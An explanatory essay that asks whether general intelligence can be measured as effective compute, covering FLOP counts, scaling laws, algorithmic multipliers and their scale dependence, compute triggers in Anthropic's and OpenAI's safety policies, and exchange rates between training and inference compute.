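# Can General Intelligence Be Measured as a Single Quantity of Effective Compute?

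## What effective compute is, and what it would mean to measure intelligence in it

Effective compute measures how much computation went into training an AI system, adjusted for how well the developers used it. It is the number of arithmetic operations multiplied by a factor for better methods. If a new method halves the operations needed to train the same model, the factor doubles, so adopting the method counts as much as doubling the operations. Forecasters use effective compute to predict when AI systems will match human experts, and AI companies have used it to decide when a model needs new safety tests. A few writers also place animal and human brains on the same scale, which amounts to treating general intelligence as a single quantity measured in effective compute.

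### Counting computation

The basic unit is the FLOP, short for floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers inside a computer. A language model is at bottom a very long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. To train it, developers run text through it in small pieces called tokens (short words or parts of words) and nudge the parameters after each batch so that the model predicts the next token a little better. Running one token through the model costs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the nudge costs about four more. That gives a rule of thumb:

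training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

OpenAI trained its 2020 model GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on about 300 billion tokens. The training run therefore took roughly 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. That would take about 25 years on one chip sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or nine days on a thousand such chips.

This total is the model's training compute, and the developer uses that compute only once, to train the model. Inference compute is what the finished model uses each time it works on a task, including any reasoning it writes out before the answer. Inference doesn't adjust the parameters, so it takes only about two operations per parameter per token. A 1,000-token answer from GPT-3 takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about a billionth of its training compute.

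Because these numbers are so large, people in the field count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. A hundredfold increase is two orders of magnitude, and a threefold increase is about half of one (0.48). Counting this way lets them add orders of magnitude instead of multiplying quantities.

What the computation buys is, in the first place, a lower loss. Loss is the model's average prediction error on text it has not seen, and it falls with more compute in a surprisingly regular way. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that regularity, typically of the form

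L = E + A / C^α

where L is the loss, C the training compute, E a floor that no amount of compute gets below, and A and α constants that researchers estimate from real training runs. When OpenAI researchers fitted an influential early law in 2020, they left out the floor and found an α of about 0.05. At that value, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase takes another 11 percent off what is left.

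### From raw compute to effective compute

A curve like that also works backwards. Given a model's loss, one can ask how much compute the old method would have needed to reach it. This is where effective compute comes from:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic multiplier

Suppose a lab trained last year's model with 10²⁴ FLOP. This year it uses 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much, and a new method that reaches any given loss with a third of the computation. Last year's method would have needed 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP to get the same result, so the new model has thirty times the effective compute of the old one. That is an increase of about 1.48 orders of magnitude, of which 1 comes from the extra computation and about 0.48 from the better method.

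The figure is meaningful only relative to a specified reference method, here last year's. It also depends on the multiplier, which researchers call the compute-equivalent gain. They measure it on a particular task at a particular scale, and it may differ for other tasks or scales.

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives one of the more careful definitions in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). A K-fold increase in effective compute is the improvement on relevant tasks that would come from giving the baseline model K times the training compute. The company therefore measures the model's performance first and then converts the result into units of compute. This means that more effective compute implies better performance, more or less by construction, on the tests that produced the number. The claim becomes informative only when a figure from one set of tests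 predicts how the model will do at something else.

### Safety triggers and forecasts

The Responsible Scaling Policy is Anthropic's voluntary set of rules for handling catastrophic risks from its models. Full testing for dangerous capabilities takes weeks of work, so the 2024 and 2025 versions used effective compute to help decide when a new model was different enough to justify it. Anthropic required the full tests when a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through them. A model qualified if it had a fourfold increase in effective compute, or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and other improvements after the main training run. The company measured those improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for their value. It planned to track effective compute on a weighted mix of data, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question.

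OpenAI had a similar rule earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set out how the company would track and guard against catastrophic risks. In its summary, quoted in the commentary *On OpenAI’s Preparedness Framework*, the company promised evaluations at every twofold increase in effective compute during a training run. If effective compute rose a hundredfold, a developer would run six rounds of tests under a twofold rule and three under a fourfold rule.

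Anthropic's original 2023 policy called for tests showing that a model would stay below a danger threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective compute. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that its techniques could not predict this with confidence, and it dropped the sixfold figure. This is limited but telling evidence that capabilities are hard to predict from effective compute, since Anthropic had good reason to want the method to work and better data than almost anyone else.

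Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from February, also drops the fourfold trigger and has no other compute trigger. It uses the phrase "effective compute" only in the changelog's account of older versions. The company now publishes risk reports every three to six months and adds an analysis whenever it releases a "significantly more capable" model, a phrase the policy does not quantify.

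The idea returned, though, in Anthropic's explanation of a version 3.0 threshold for AI that speeds up AI research so much that two years of progress fit into one. After readers asked what "progress" meant, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant progress in the models' aggregate capabilities, not the productivity of its researchers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), from July, gives an example in a footnote. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the "effective scaleup" is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring something like 81-fold, the same as two normal years in a row (9 × 9). The example therefore measures progress in orders of magnitude of effective compute and treats each ninefold increase as the same amount of progress, whatever the starting point.

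In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that training compute had not been growing faster. It took the rate from Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (a single score that the research group Epoch AI fits to results on dozens of tests), so it did not measure effective compute directly. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that a few days later the company told investors it had met the threshold, based on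 what it expects from future models.

Commentators move freely between benchmark scores and effective compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, treats overall AI capabilities as effective compute, the product of training compute and the multipliers that researchers discover. If capabilities advance twice as fast while compute grows at its old pace, the multipliers have to grow more than twice as fast, and Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times. The numbers in the footnote give a similar answer. Effective compute ordinarily grows 9-fold a year, threefold from compute and threefold from better methods. Doubling that rate means growing 81-fold, and if compute still supplies only threefold, better methods have to supply 27-fold, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. The arithmetic is correct, but it applies to capabilities only if a doubled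 rate on the benchmark index is also a doubled rate in orders of magnitude of effective compute, and that assumption needs justification.

The best-known forecast in these units is older. It appeared in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, an essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI. Aschenbrenner estimated that raw training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, so effective compute grew roughly tenfold a year. By this count, 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude separated GPT-2, from 2019, from GPT-4, from 2023. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-schooler, while granting that the comparison was imperfect. He forecast another three to six orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and with them another jump in ability of about the same size. Gains from things like tool use and written-out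 reasoning were hard to put on the same scale, so he put them in a separate category, "unhobbling". Anthropic's calendar rule avoided the same difficulty.

### Barak's local currency

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more modest case in *The (local) unit of intelligence is FLOPs*, arguing that FLOPs measure intelligence only within limits. He compares them to dollars, which are a decent measure of wealth within one country and period, even though they miss future earnings and social connections. Dollars become unreliable across countries and centuries. Barak thinks neurons work similarly for animals. Within the genus *Homo*, species with bigger brains were, to a first approximation, more intelligent. But elephants have larger brains than humans and are not considered more intelligent.

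Barak argues that the intelligence of language models can be measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. A model trained with more compute will be more intelligent, as long as developers keep to one architecture (the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models) and follow good practice in balancing model size against data. The argument rests partly on the fact that, when Barak wrote, more than 99.9 percent of training compute went into pretraining, the long first phase of next-token prediction, and the rest into the fine-tuning that turns the result into a helpful assistant. Barak concludes that a model's intelligence comes from pretraining and that fine-tuning makes it useful.

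Barak reports that in head-to-head comparisons by users, small, well-tuned models could compete with models that had ten times the parameters. Since developers usually increase the data along with the parameters, that means about a hundred times the compute. This is awkward for a compute-based measure of intelligence, and Barak responds that usefulness and intelligence are different things. That may be true, but the distinction requires a way to detect intelligence apart from usefulness, and using FLOP to detect it would make the argument circular. Barak admits that the claim can look like a tautology. The premise about pretraining is also dated, since developers now put far more compute into later phases of training.

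Barak counts raw FLOP. Effective compute can be seen as an attempt to add multipliers to that count, so that FLOP spent in 2020 and FLOP spent in 2026 can be expressed in the same unit. The essay does not propose a universal scale for ranking humans, elephants and GPT-4, and Barak doubts that a one-dimensional comparison is possible at all, since humans outdo elephants on most counts but elephants have impressive memories.

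### Three claims, and the scales they need

People who talk about intelligence in units of compute may be making different claims. The weakest is that among models of the same kind, more effective compute usually makes a better model. This is Barak's position with exchange rates added. A stronger claim is that a single number ranks all AI systems, whatever their design or strengths. The strongest is that one number ranks humans, animals and machines together. Aschenbrenner leans towards this claim when he compares models to students of different ages, though only as an analogy.

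How demanding each of these is depends on the type of scale it requires for intelligence. The psychologist S. S. Stevens published a classification of scales in 1946, and three of its types matter here. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, topaz is 8, corundum 9 and diamond 10, so each scratches the ones below it, but the gap in hardness between corundum and diamond is several times the gap between topaz and corundum. On an interval scale, equal differences mean equal amounts, so going from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as warm as 10, because the zero is set by convention. A ratio scale, such as the one for mass, has a real zero, so "twice as much" is meaningful.

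FLOP are on a ratio scale, but measuring intelligence in FLOP doesn't by itself put intelligence on one. Similarly, the length of the mercury column in a thermometer is on a ratio scale, but a column twice as long does not mean that the room is twice as hot. Until someone shows that equal differences in length correspond to equal differences in temperature, we can use the length only to rank temperatures.

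The claim about models of the same kind requires only an ordinal scale within each family. Researchers can test it by training a bigger model in the same way and checking the result.

Ranking all AI systems also requires only an order, but that order has to cover every pair, which is hard when systems have different strengths. Suppose one model performs as if it had 30 times a baseline's compute on coding tests and 5 times on science tests, while another scores 10 and 12. With equal weights, the first model ranks higher, by about 12 to 11 (using geometric averages, since the scores are multiples). If science gets three quarters of the weight, the second ranks higher, by about 11 to 8. Without a reason to prefer one set of weights, there is no fact about which model ranks higher. Anthropic's plan to use a *weighted* mix of data involved such a choice, which is reasonable in a policy about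 particular dangers but much less so in a theory of intelligence.

Statements about the pace of progress make sense only on an interval scale. "Twice as fast" in Anthropic's footnote assumes that going from 1 to 9 is as much progress as going from 9 to 81. Aschenbrenner's inference that a similar number of orders of magnitude will bring a similar jump in ability also depends on an interval scale. That inference could fail even if every model with more effective compute were better than every model with less.

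Forecasting when machines will reach human level requires only that ability rise with effective compute and that we know where humans fall on that scale. If human level were three orders of magnitude away and effective compute grew tenfold a year, machines would reach it in three years, whether or not each tenfold increase added the same amount of ability. The hard part is finding where humans fall. Calling a system "ten times as intelligent as a person" would require a ratio scale for intelligence itself, with a true zero, and it is hard to say what zero intelligence would be.

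To put humans, animals and machines on one scale of effective compute, then, someone has to carry out five conversions:

1. Better algorithms into compute, so that an improved method is worth a definite multiple of FLOP.
2. Different uses of compute into one total, so that FLOP spent on training and FLOP spent on answering can offset each other at a known rate.
3. Scores on many tests into one ability, which requires that the scores rise and fall together closely enough for a single number to stand in for them.
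4. That ability into compute, by a relation that holds beyond the models used to fit it.
5. Brains into the same units, with some figure for the operations a brain performs and for the training it gets over a lifetime or from evolution.

If the figure for the human brain is off by a factor of a thousand, a forecast that assumes tenfold growth a year is off by three years, which is a serious but tolerable error. But if the test scores don't reflect a single ability, the other conversions are meaningless because there is no single quantity to convert.

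## Converting better algorithms into extra compute

The multiplier in effective compute, the compute-equivalent gain, has a precise definition. It is the number f(C) for which

new method with C / f(C) FLOP = same performance as old method with C FLOP

If f(C) is 3 for every C, the new method has the same effect as tripling compute for everyone who adopts it, from a student with one chip to the largest company. On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, the new method's curve is the old curve shifted left by a fixed distance. The usual formula for effective compute has a single multiplier, so it is accurate only if f(C) is constant.

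### When the gain changes with scale

Real curves need not be parallel. Take an old method under which the reducible loss (the part above the floor E) falls as C^−0.05, and a new one under which it falls as C^−0.06. Count C in multiples of the compute at which the two curves cross, so that both methods do equally well at C = 1. To match the old method at C, the new one needs an amount x such that x^−0.06 = C^−0.05. That gives x = C^(5/6), and so

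f(C) = C / C^(5/6) = C^(1/6)

The gain is 10 at a million times the crossing point, 100 at a trillion times, and one tenth at a millionth. A researcher who compared the methods on very small models would find the new one ten times worse and might well discard it.

The answer also depends on which model one starts from. An old-method model at C = 10⁶ matches a new-method model at 10⁵, a factor of 10. But a new-method model at 10⁶ matches an old-method model at 10^7.2, a factor of about 16. Every tenfold increase in the new method's compute is equivalent to about a sixteenfold increase in the old method's. Effective compute would therefore grow faster than raw compute for years after the invention, even if nobody invented anything else.

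### Estimates that assume one multiplier

Early work reported the gain as a single number. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, retrained a series of published image classifiers and counted the FLOP each needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that set off the boom in neural networks. A classifier matched AlexNet if its top five guesses included the right label for 79.1 percent of the test photographs. By 2019, EfficientNet needed only 1/44 of the compute to do this, because it took 1/22 as many passes through the training data and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months.

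The 44-fold gain depends partly on how long AlexNet was trained. AlexNet was within half a percentage point of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. In machine translation, Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in three years. They also multiplied a 25-fold gain up to 2018 by the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs, and got a 7.5-million-fold increase in effective compute. They called this part of their work speculative and warned that some such comparisons yield an astronomical number without much meaning. In those cases, they recommended looking at the whole curve of performance against compute.

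The standard estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a scaling law to published results for about 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The law multiplies the number of parameters and the number of training tokens by factors that grow exponentially with the date of publication. These factors depend only on the date, so they are the same for a tiny model and a huge one published in the same month. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

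Extended from 2014 to 2023, that trend implies a gain of about 22,000-fold. (Later papers often give the period as 2012 to 2023, the span of the data.) Raw compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute would have grown about 22-billion-fold. Ho and colleagues acknowledged that no pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000-fold, and they gave scale dependence as a reason to distrust the extrapolation. Parker Whitfill has argued that such data also have a selection problem, because compute and measured efficiency are correlated, and that correcting for it might cut the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

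### Looking for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to identify the inventions behind the gain. They began with ablations, experiments that swap out one part of a working system at a time. In a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they replaced each newer part in turn with an older one and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

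Most of the parts mattered little. The biggest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving normalisation (a step that keeps the network's internal numbers at a steady size) from after each layer's computation to before it. A modern optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, gave a 1.67-fold gain over the classic one. A newer way of encoding each token's position in the text gave 1.44-fold, and a newer activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, gave 1.17-fold. The schedule for shrinking the adjustments during training made a difference of less than 5 percent.

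The gains from separate improvements also do not multiply. From a pre-transformer network to the modern transformer, the product of the separate gains is 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. For the four changes that separate an early transformer from a modern one, the product is 3.55 and the measured gain was 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that modern components work better together, so removing one from a modern system does more harm than its absence did in the old one. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because these measured gains come from smoothed curves. Individual training runs give 5.9 instead of 7.9 and 2.7 instead of 1.33, so most of the shortfall for the four transformer changes may be an artefact of curve fitting.

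A larger experiment gave a similar result. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained every combination of seven yearly model recipes and seven yearly text collections from 2019 to 2025. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, they credited the newer data with a 12-fold gain and the newer recipes with a 3.7-fold gain, which multiply to 44. But comparing the 2019 pair directly with the 2025 pair gave a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. This gap fits poorly with their conclusion that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, though noise in the tests may explain some of it. Even so, multiplying the advertised gains of a year's inventions is likely to give too large a number.

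Even with generous allowances for better data and other things they did not test, Gundlach and colleagues found less than a 100-fold gain in small models. To see how the gain changes with scale, they trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and compared them with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), the standard design for language before the transformer. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward, whereas a transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens directly. With a loss floor of 1.9, the LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 (a total loss of 5.3, the same measurement as above), and 29 times as much to reach 2.5.

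The fitted exponents were 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. By the same algebra as in the worked example, the gain from LSTM to modern transformer grows as C^0.28, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The curves for the two transformers are almost parallel, so a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain between them by only about 1.1.

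### How to split a compute budget

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers split a fixed number of FLOP between model size and training text, not in the network's design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised putting most of any increase in compute, C, into a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and tokens should grow about equally, and trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

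Gundlach and colleagues took the Chinchilla law as correct and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following Kaplan's advice:

M(C) = 1.85 × 10⁻²⁰ × C × (28,738 / C^0.2482 + 20.34 / C^0.0756)^6.512

The formula gives a factor of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP. The factor falls to almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹, so around that scale Kaplan's advice was as good as Chinchilla's, then rises to 3.4 at 10²² and nearly 18 at 10²⁴. The gain from the correction therefore depends heavily on how much compute a developer uses. Ho and colleagues had estimated a two- to fourfold gain for the largest models of their time, which agrees well with the formula. The field's actual gain is harder to estimate because, for many models, nobody outside knows which recipe the developers followed.

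### Adding up to 2023

Gundlach and colleagues then extended all these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for the training compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, switching from the LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule is equivalent to having 352 times as much compute, and the Chinchilla correction multiplies that by 3.7. Everything else they counted contributes a factor of 2.6, most of it from mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The combined gain is about 3,360-fold.

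The two scale-dependent changes account for 3.11 of the total 3.53 orders of magnitude, or 88 percent. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total would be only about 20-fold. On this reading, much of what looked like a steady stream of inventions was a design from 2017 giving larger gains as compute budgets grew.

The 22,000-fold estimate extrapolates well beyond the experiments behind it, which took three days on eight 2017-model graphics chips. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the largest runs used roughly 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five further orders of magnitude. The total falls to 485-fold if the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's is 25 percent smaller than measured, and rises to 35,860-fold if it is 25 percent larger. Researchers have also put far more effort into scaling transformers than LSTMs, and a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap.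 Anson Ho, the estimate's first author, calls the extrapolation heroic in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), but accepts that scale dependence probably matters.

The rise from 7.9 to 29, however, is in or near the range that Gundlach and colleagues measured, so it doesn't depend on the long extrapolation. Earlier work on speech models also found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs do. Several other studies found little difference in exponents between architectures or optimisers, which fits the near-parallel curves of the two transformers. There is therefore good evidence that the gain from replacing LSTMs with transformers grows with scale, but little evidence that this is true of architecture changes in general.

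There is also some evidence that the 88 percent is too low. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two papers in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts models also grows with compute. One estimates a sevenfold advantage at 10²² FLOP and the other a 20-fold advantage at 10²⁰ FLOP, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed a constant twofold advantage.

Some gains may shrink with scale. Small models have little capacity and benefit from carefully filtered text, but large models can learn from almost any text, and strict filtering leaves them with too little training data. Patel and Han expect their 12-fold gain from data to matter less in large models for this reason, and Forethought cites a paper according to which no filtering is best when there is enough compute.

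### What else the multiplier depends on

Thomas Larsen makes a general case against effective FLOP in a short post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. He argues that the figure depends on the scale, the reference method and the test, and that people who use it, including AI companies, often don't say which they mean.

Estimates of the effective compute gained by switching to the transformer vary widely, though none need be wrong. Hernandez and Brown found a 61-fold gain in translation over a 2014 design. Ho and colleagues, who assumed a multiplier that hardly varies with scale, estimated 7.2-fold, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7. Gundlach and colleagues found 7.9-fold or 29-fold depending on the loss, and about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

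Whether there has been any progress can even depend on the choice of reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The compute-equivalent gain of these models grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2, with no growth, when measured against ordinary transformers. If the papers that Forethought cites are right, the growth rate against ordinary transformers is above zero, but still far below 63 percent a year.

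The dependence on the test is clearest for improvements that developers make after the main training run. Letting a model write out its reasoning can greatly improve its answers to hard questions, but, as Larsen points out, it does not reduce the model's loss on ordinary text, so a scale based on loss would not register the improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, instead estimates how much more training compute would have raised a benchmark score by the same amount. According to Epoch AI, the answer was usually between 5 and 30 times for a single technique, but it varied with the benchmark.

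The multiplier has to vary between benchmarks, because the conversion divides by how much a benchmark's score rises with compute. Suppose a technique adds 6 points to a model's score on each of two tests. On one, ten times the compute would also have added 6 points, so the technique counts as a tenfold gain. On the other, each tenfold increase in compute adds only 2 points. Gaining 6 points takes three such increases, so the same technique counts as a thousandfold gain. As the points gained from extra compute approach zero, the multiplier goes to infinity. Larsen describes an extreme case in which LSTMs stop improving with scale. A switch to transformers could then register as a million-fold gain in effective FLOP even though the new models were only slightly better.

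Even the ranking of two recipes can depend on the test. Patel and Han found that a later recipe, NeoX, was less efficient than the older GPT-2 recipe at 10¹⁹ FLOP on their set of ten fairly easy benchmarks, but better on the loss for a collection of educational web text. They attribute this partly to noise, but they also expect quite different multipliers on tests of coding or problem solving.

Some of the apparent agreement between published rates is accidental too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates in which the cost of reaching a given performance halves every 6 to 8 months. Two are for training a model and the third is for running one, so they do not confirm each other.

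Finally, a count of training FLOP may omit some of the compute a model depended on. In distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities and took 3 percent of the teacher's training compute. Leaving out the teacher's compute makes this look like a gain of more than 30-fold. Distillation also only reproduces existing abilities with less compute. A developer whose largest model took 10²⁵ FLOP can't use distillation to get a better model from another 10²⁵ FLOP, although a general compute multiplier would imply that it could.

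Larsen would rather use benchmark scores directly than effective FLOP. A company could run its full safety tests after every 5 percent improvement on some cheap benchmark. Developers could game such a rule, but they could game effective FLOP in the same way, since it is also measured on a benchmark. The suggestion is sensible for safety triggers, but it doesn't help compare systems that haven't been tested on the same benchmark. Making such comparisons is the reason for wanting a common unit.

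### If compute stops growing

As long as compute keeps growing, forecasters can ignore some of this, because scale-dependent gains keep arriving on schedule. The difference shows when compute stands still. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, study whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own progress without more hardware. In an appendix they set two formulas side by side, with T for training compute and A for the quality of the algorithms:

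capability = A × T

capability = min(A, T) × T

The standard assumption is that capability equals the product A × T. If compute stops growing at T = 100, improving A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, and improving A to 1,000 raises it to 100,000. Under this assumption, capability keeps rising as long as researchers keep finding better algorithms.

In min(A, T) × T, better algorithms raise capability only up to the level that the available compute can support. Raising A from 10 to 100 again raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Capability then stays at 10,000, which is T², however good the algorithms get. AI researchers working on a fixed stock of chips would eventually stop making progress until someone built more chips.

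Cunningham and colleagues offer the second formula as an extreme case but don't adopt it. They write that the work of Gundlach and colleagues shows "conclusively" that the first formula is wrong, which is a strong word for experiments on models of at most 29 million parameters. In the main text they keep the product A × T for their own calibration, but warn that it assumes progress is independent of scale.

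They also suggest that the wall might not exist, because of what economists call directed technical change. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing and looked for methods to suit. If compute were fixed, they would have strong reason to look for methods that get more out of the same compute, as university groups with few chips already do.

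Patel and Han held the compute budget fixed at a level far below what the leading companies use. Progress was slower, at about 1.6-fold a year compared with the threefold that Ho and colleagues estimated, but it did not stop, even though probably few of the people who developed those training recipes were trying to improve runs of 10¹⁹ FLOP. This is evidence against a hard limit that stops algorithmic progress when compute is fixed. Nobody has tested how much faster progress would be if thousands of researchers, human or artificial, worked on improving results at a fixed budget.

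### One multiplier over a short range

A defender of effective compute can reply that any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough range, so one multiplier should work over a small enough range of scale. The historical data are at least compatible with this. Ho and colleagues also fitted versions of their model in which the exponents change over time. The version with a constant trend predicted held-out results better, but by such a small margin that the test barely distinguishes the two. Hernandez and Brown found nearly the same doubling time, 16 and 17 months, for two different levels of accuracy, though for different starting models and periods.

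The exponents that Gundlach and colleagues fitted allow a more direct check. They imply that, when the reference model's compute grows, the multiplier drifts by the following factors:

| Growth in compute | LSTM to modern transformer | Early to modern transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.4 | 1.05 |
| 10-fold | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 1,000-fold | 6.9 | 1.3 |
| 100,000-fold | 25 | 1.6 |

The defence is strong within the transformer family, because the multiplier drifts by less than a factor of two even over five orders of magnitude. That is less than the uncertainty in most published estimates. When the architecture changes, the multiplier is acceptable for comparing one year's models with the next year's, but poor for longer periods. This is roughly what we would expect from Boaz Barak's comparison with a local currency.

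Chaining estimates for short periods to cover a long one, as statisticians do with consumer prices, gives a different answer from a direct comparison. A chained index would include a gain of about 77-fold when the transformer replaced the LSTM in 2017, and no further gain from the transformer after that, since everyone was already using it. Comparing the transformer directly with the LSTM at 2023 budgets gives a gain of at least 352-fold.

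These errors shift forecast dates by less than their size suggests. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the gap between 77 and 352, two thirds of an order of magnitude, amounts to about eight months. The full range of the 2023 total, from 485 to 35,860, amounts to a little under two years. That is tolerable for a forecaster who expects compute to keep growing, but one who expects algorithms to keep improving on a fixed stock of chips cannot infer the future rate of progress from the historical multiplier.

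## Whether compute for training and compute for running a model can be added up

Developers use computation on a language model in three main stages: pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference. Pretraining used to take nearly all of it. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems, usually ones with checkable answers, and the training makes whatever led to success more likely. Inference is the computation done each time someone uses the finished model.

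The sum of training and inference compute measures ability only if a FLOP adds the same amount to ability wherever the developer spends it, or if a fixed exchange rate corrects for the difference. The plain sum fails for a single task. A million-token answer from GPT-3 would raise the total by only about a millionth, even if the extra reasoning turned a wrong answer into a right one. Researchers therefore state exchange rates as multiples, such as how many times more inference compute makes up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

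### Training against search in Hex

The classic measurement comes from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained about 200 agents to play Hex, a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. The agents used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network learns by playing against itself and searches through possible continuations before each move. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training, played the snapshots against each other and rated them on the Elo scale, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. In the range where agents improved steadily, ten times the training compute added about 500 Elo points. An agent with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of the games.

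The size of the search can be changed after training, and Jones varied it from 1 to 512 positions per move. On a 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute let an agent play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute, until the search was down to a single position. Jones had expected search during the game to take much less compute than training, and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. He thinks this is because a search has to improve play in only one position, whereas training has to improve it across all the positions that might come up.

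Since the rate relates multiples to multiples, the quantity that stays constant along it is a product instead of a sum:

training compute × (inference compute)^0.85

The exponent is 0.85 because 15^0.85 is about 10. If the exponent were the same everywhere, this product would be a good single measure for Hex players.

The exchange rate between training and search varies with playing strength. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, repeated and extended the experiment. Among weak players, ten times the training replaced about 40 times the search. Close to perfect play, 40 times the training replaced only about 13 times the search, or roughly fivefold for each tenfold increase in training. The exponent therefore rises from about 0.6 to about 1.5. Larger networks alone got to within about 500 Elo points of perfect play, and agents needed more search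 to go further. At perfect play, training and search could no longer be traded for each other, because only one combination of the two reached it most efficiently.

### Exchange rates for language models

Villalobos and Atkinson also looked at other ways to trade the two kinds of compute. For most language tasks, they expected that using 10 to 100 times as much compute for inference could make up for using a tenth as much for training. The trade can go much further when answers are easy to check, as with a formal proof or a program that has automatic tests, because a developer can generate many attempts and keep one that works. Then 100,000 to a million times the inference compute might replace 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. When checking was difficult, repeated attempts stopped helping after about 28 times the inference compute, which was equivalent to a tenfold increase in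 training compute.

These estimates predate reasoning models, but later data look similar. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* compares models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The smaller model needed 1.6 million tokens to match the 111,300-token performance of a model with ten times its training compute, or about 14 times as many tokens. This is close to Jones's 15 partly by luck, since each token from a smaller model takes less compute. If the smaller model had about a third of the parameters, as an equal split between parameters and data would imply, it used only four or five times the FLOP. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) finds the same trade within a single model, OLMo-2-32B, whose later checkpoints needed less inference to solve a given number of adversarially altered school maths problems.

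A developer who wants to know how to spend a budget also has to consider how much work the model will do over its lifetime. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (2024) compares a small model that gets extra inference with a larger model that doesn't. Let the small model have N parameters, P pretraining tokens and Q tokens of lifetime inference. It costs 6NP + 2NQ FLOP. A model M times larger costs M times as much to train on the same text and M times as much to run. For the same total, the developer could instead multiply the small model's inference by

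k = M + 3(M − 1) × P / Q

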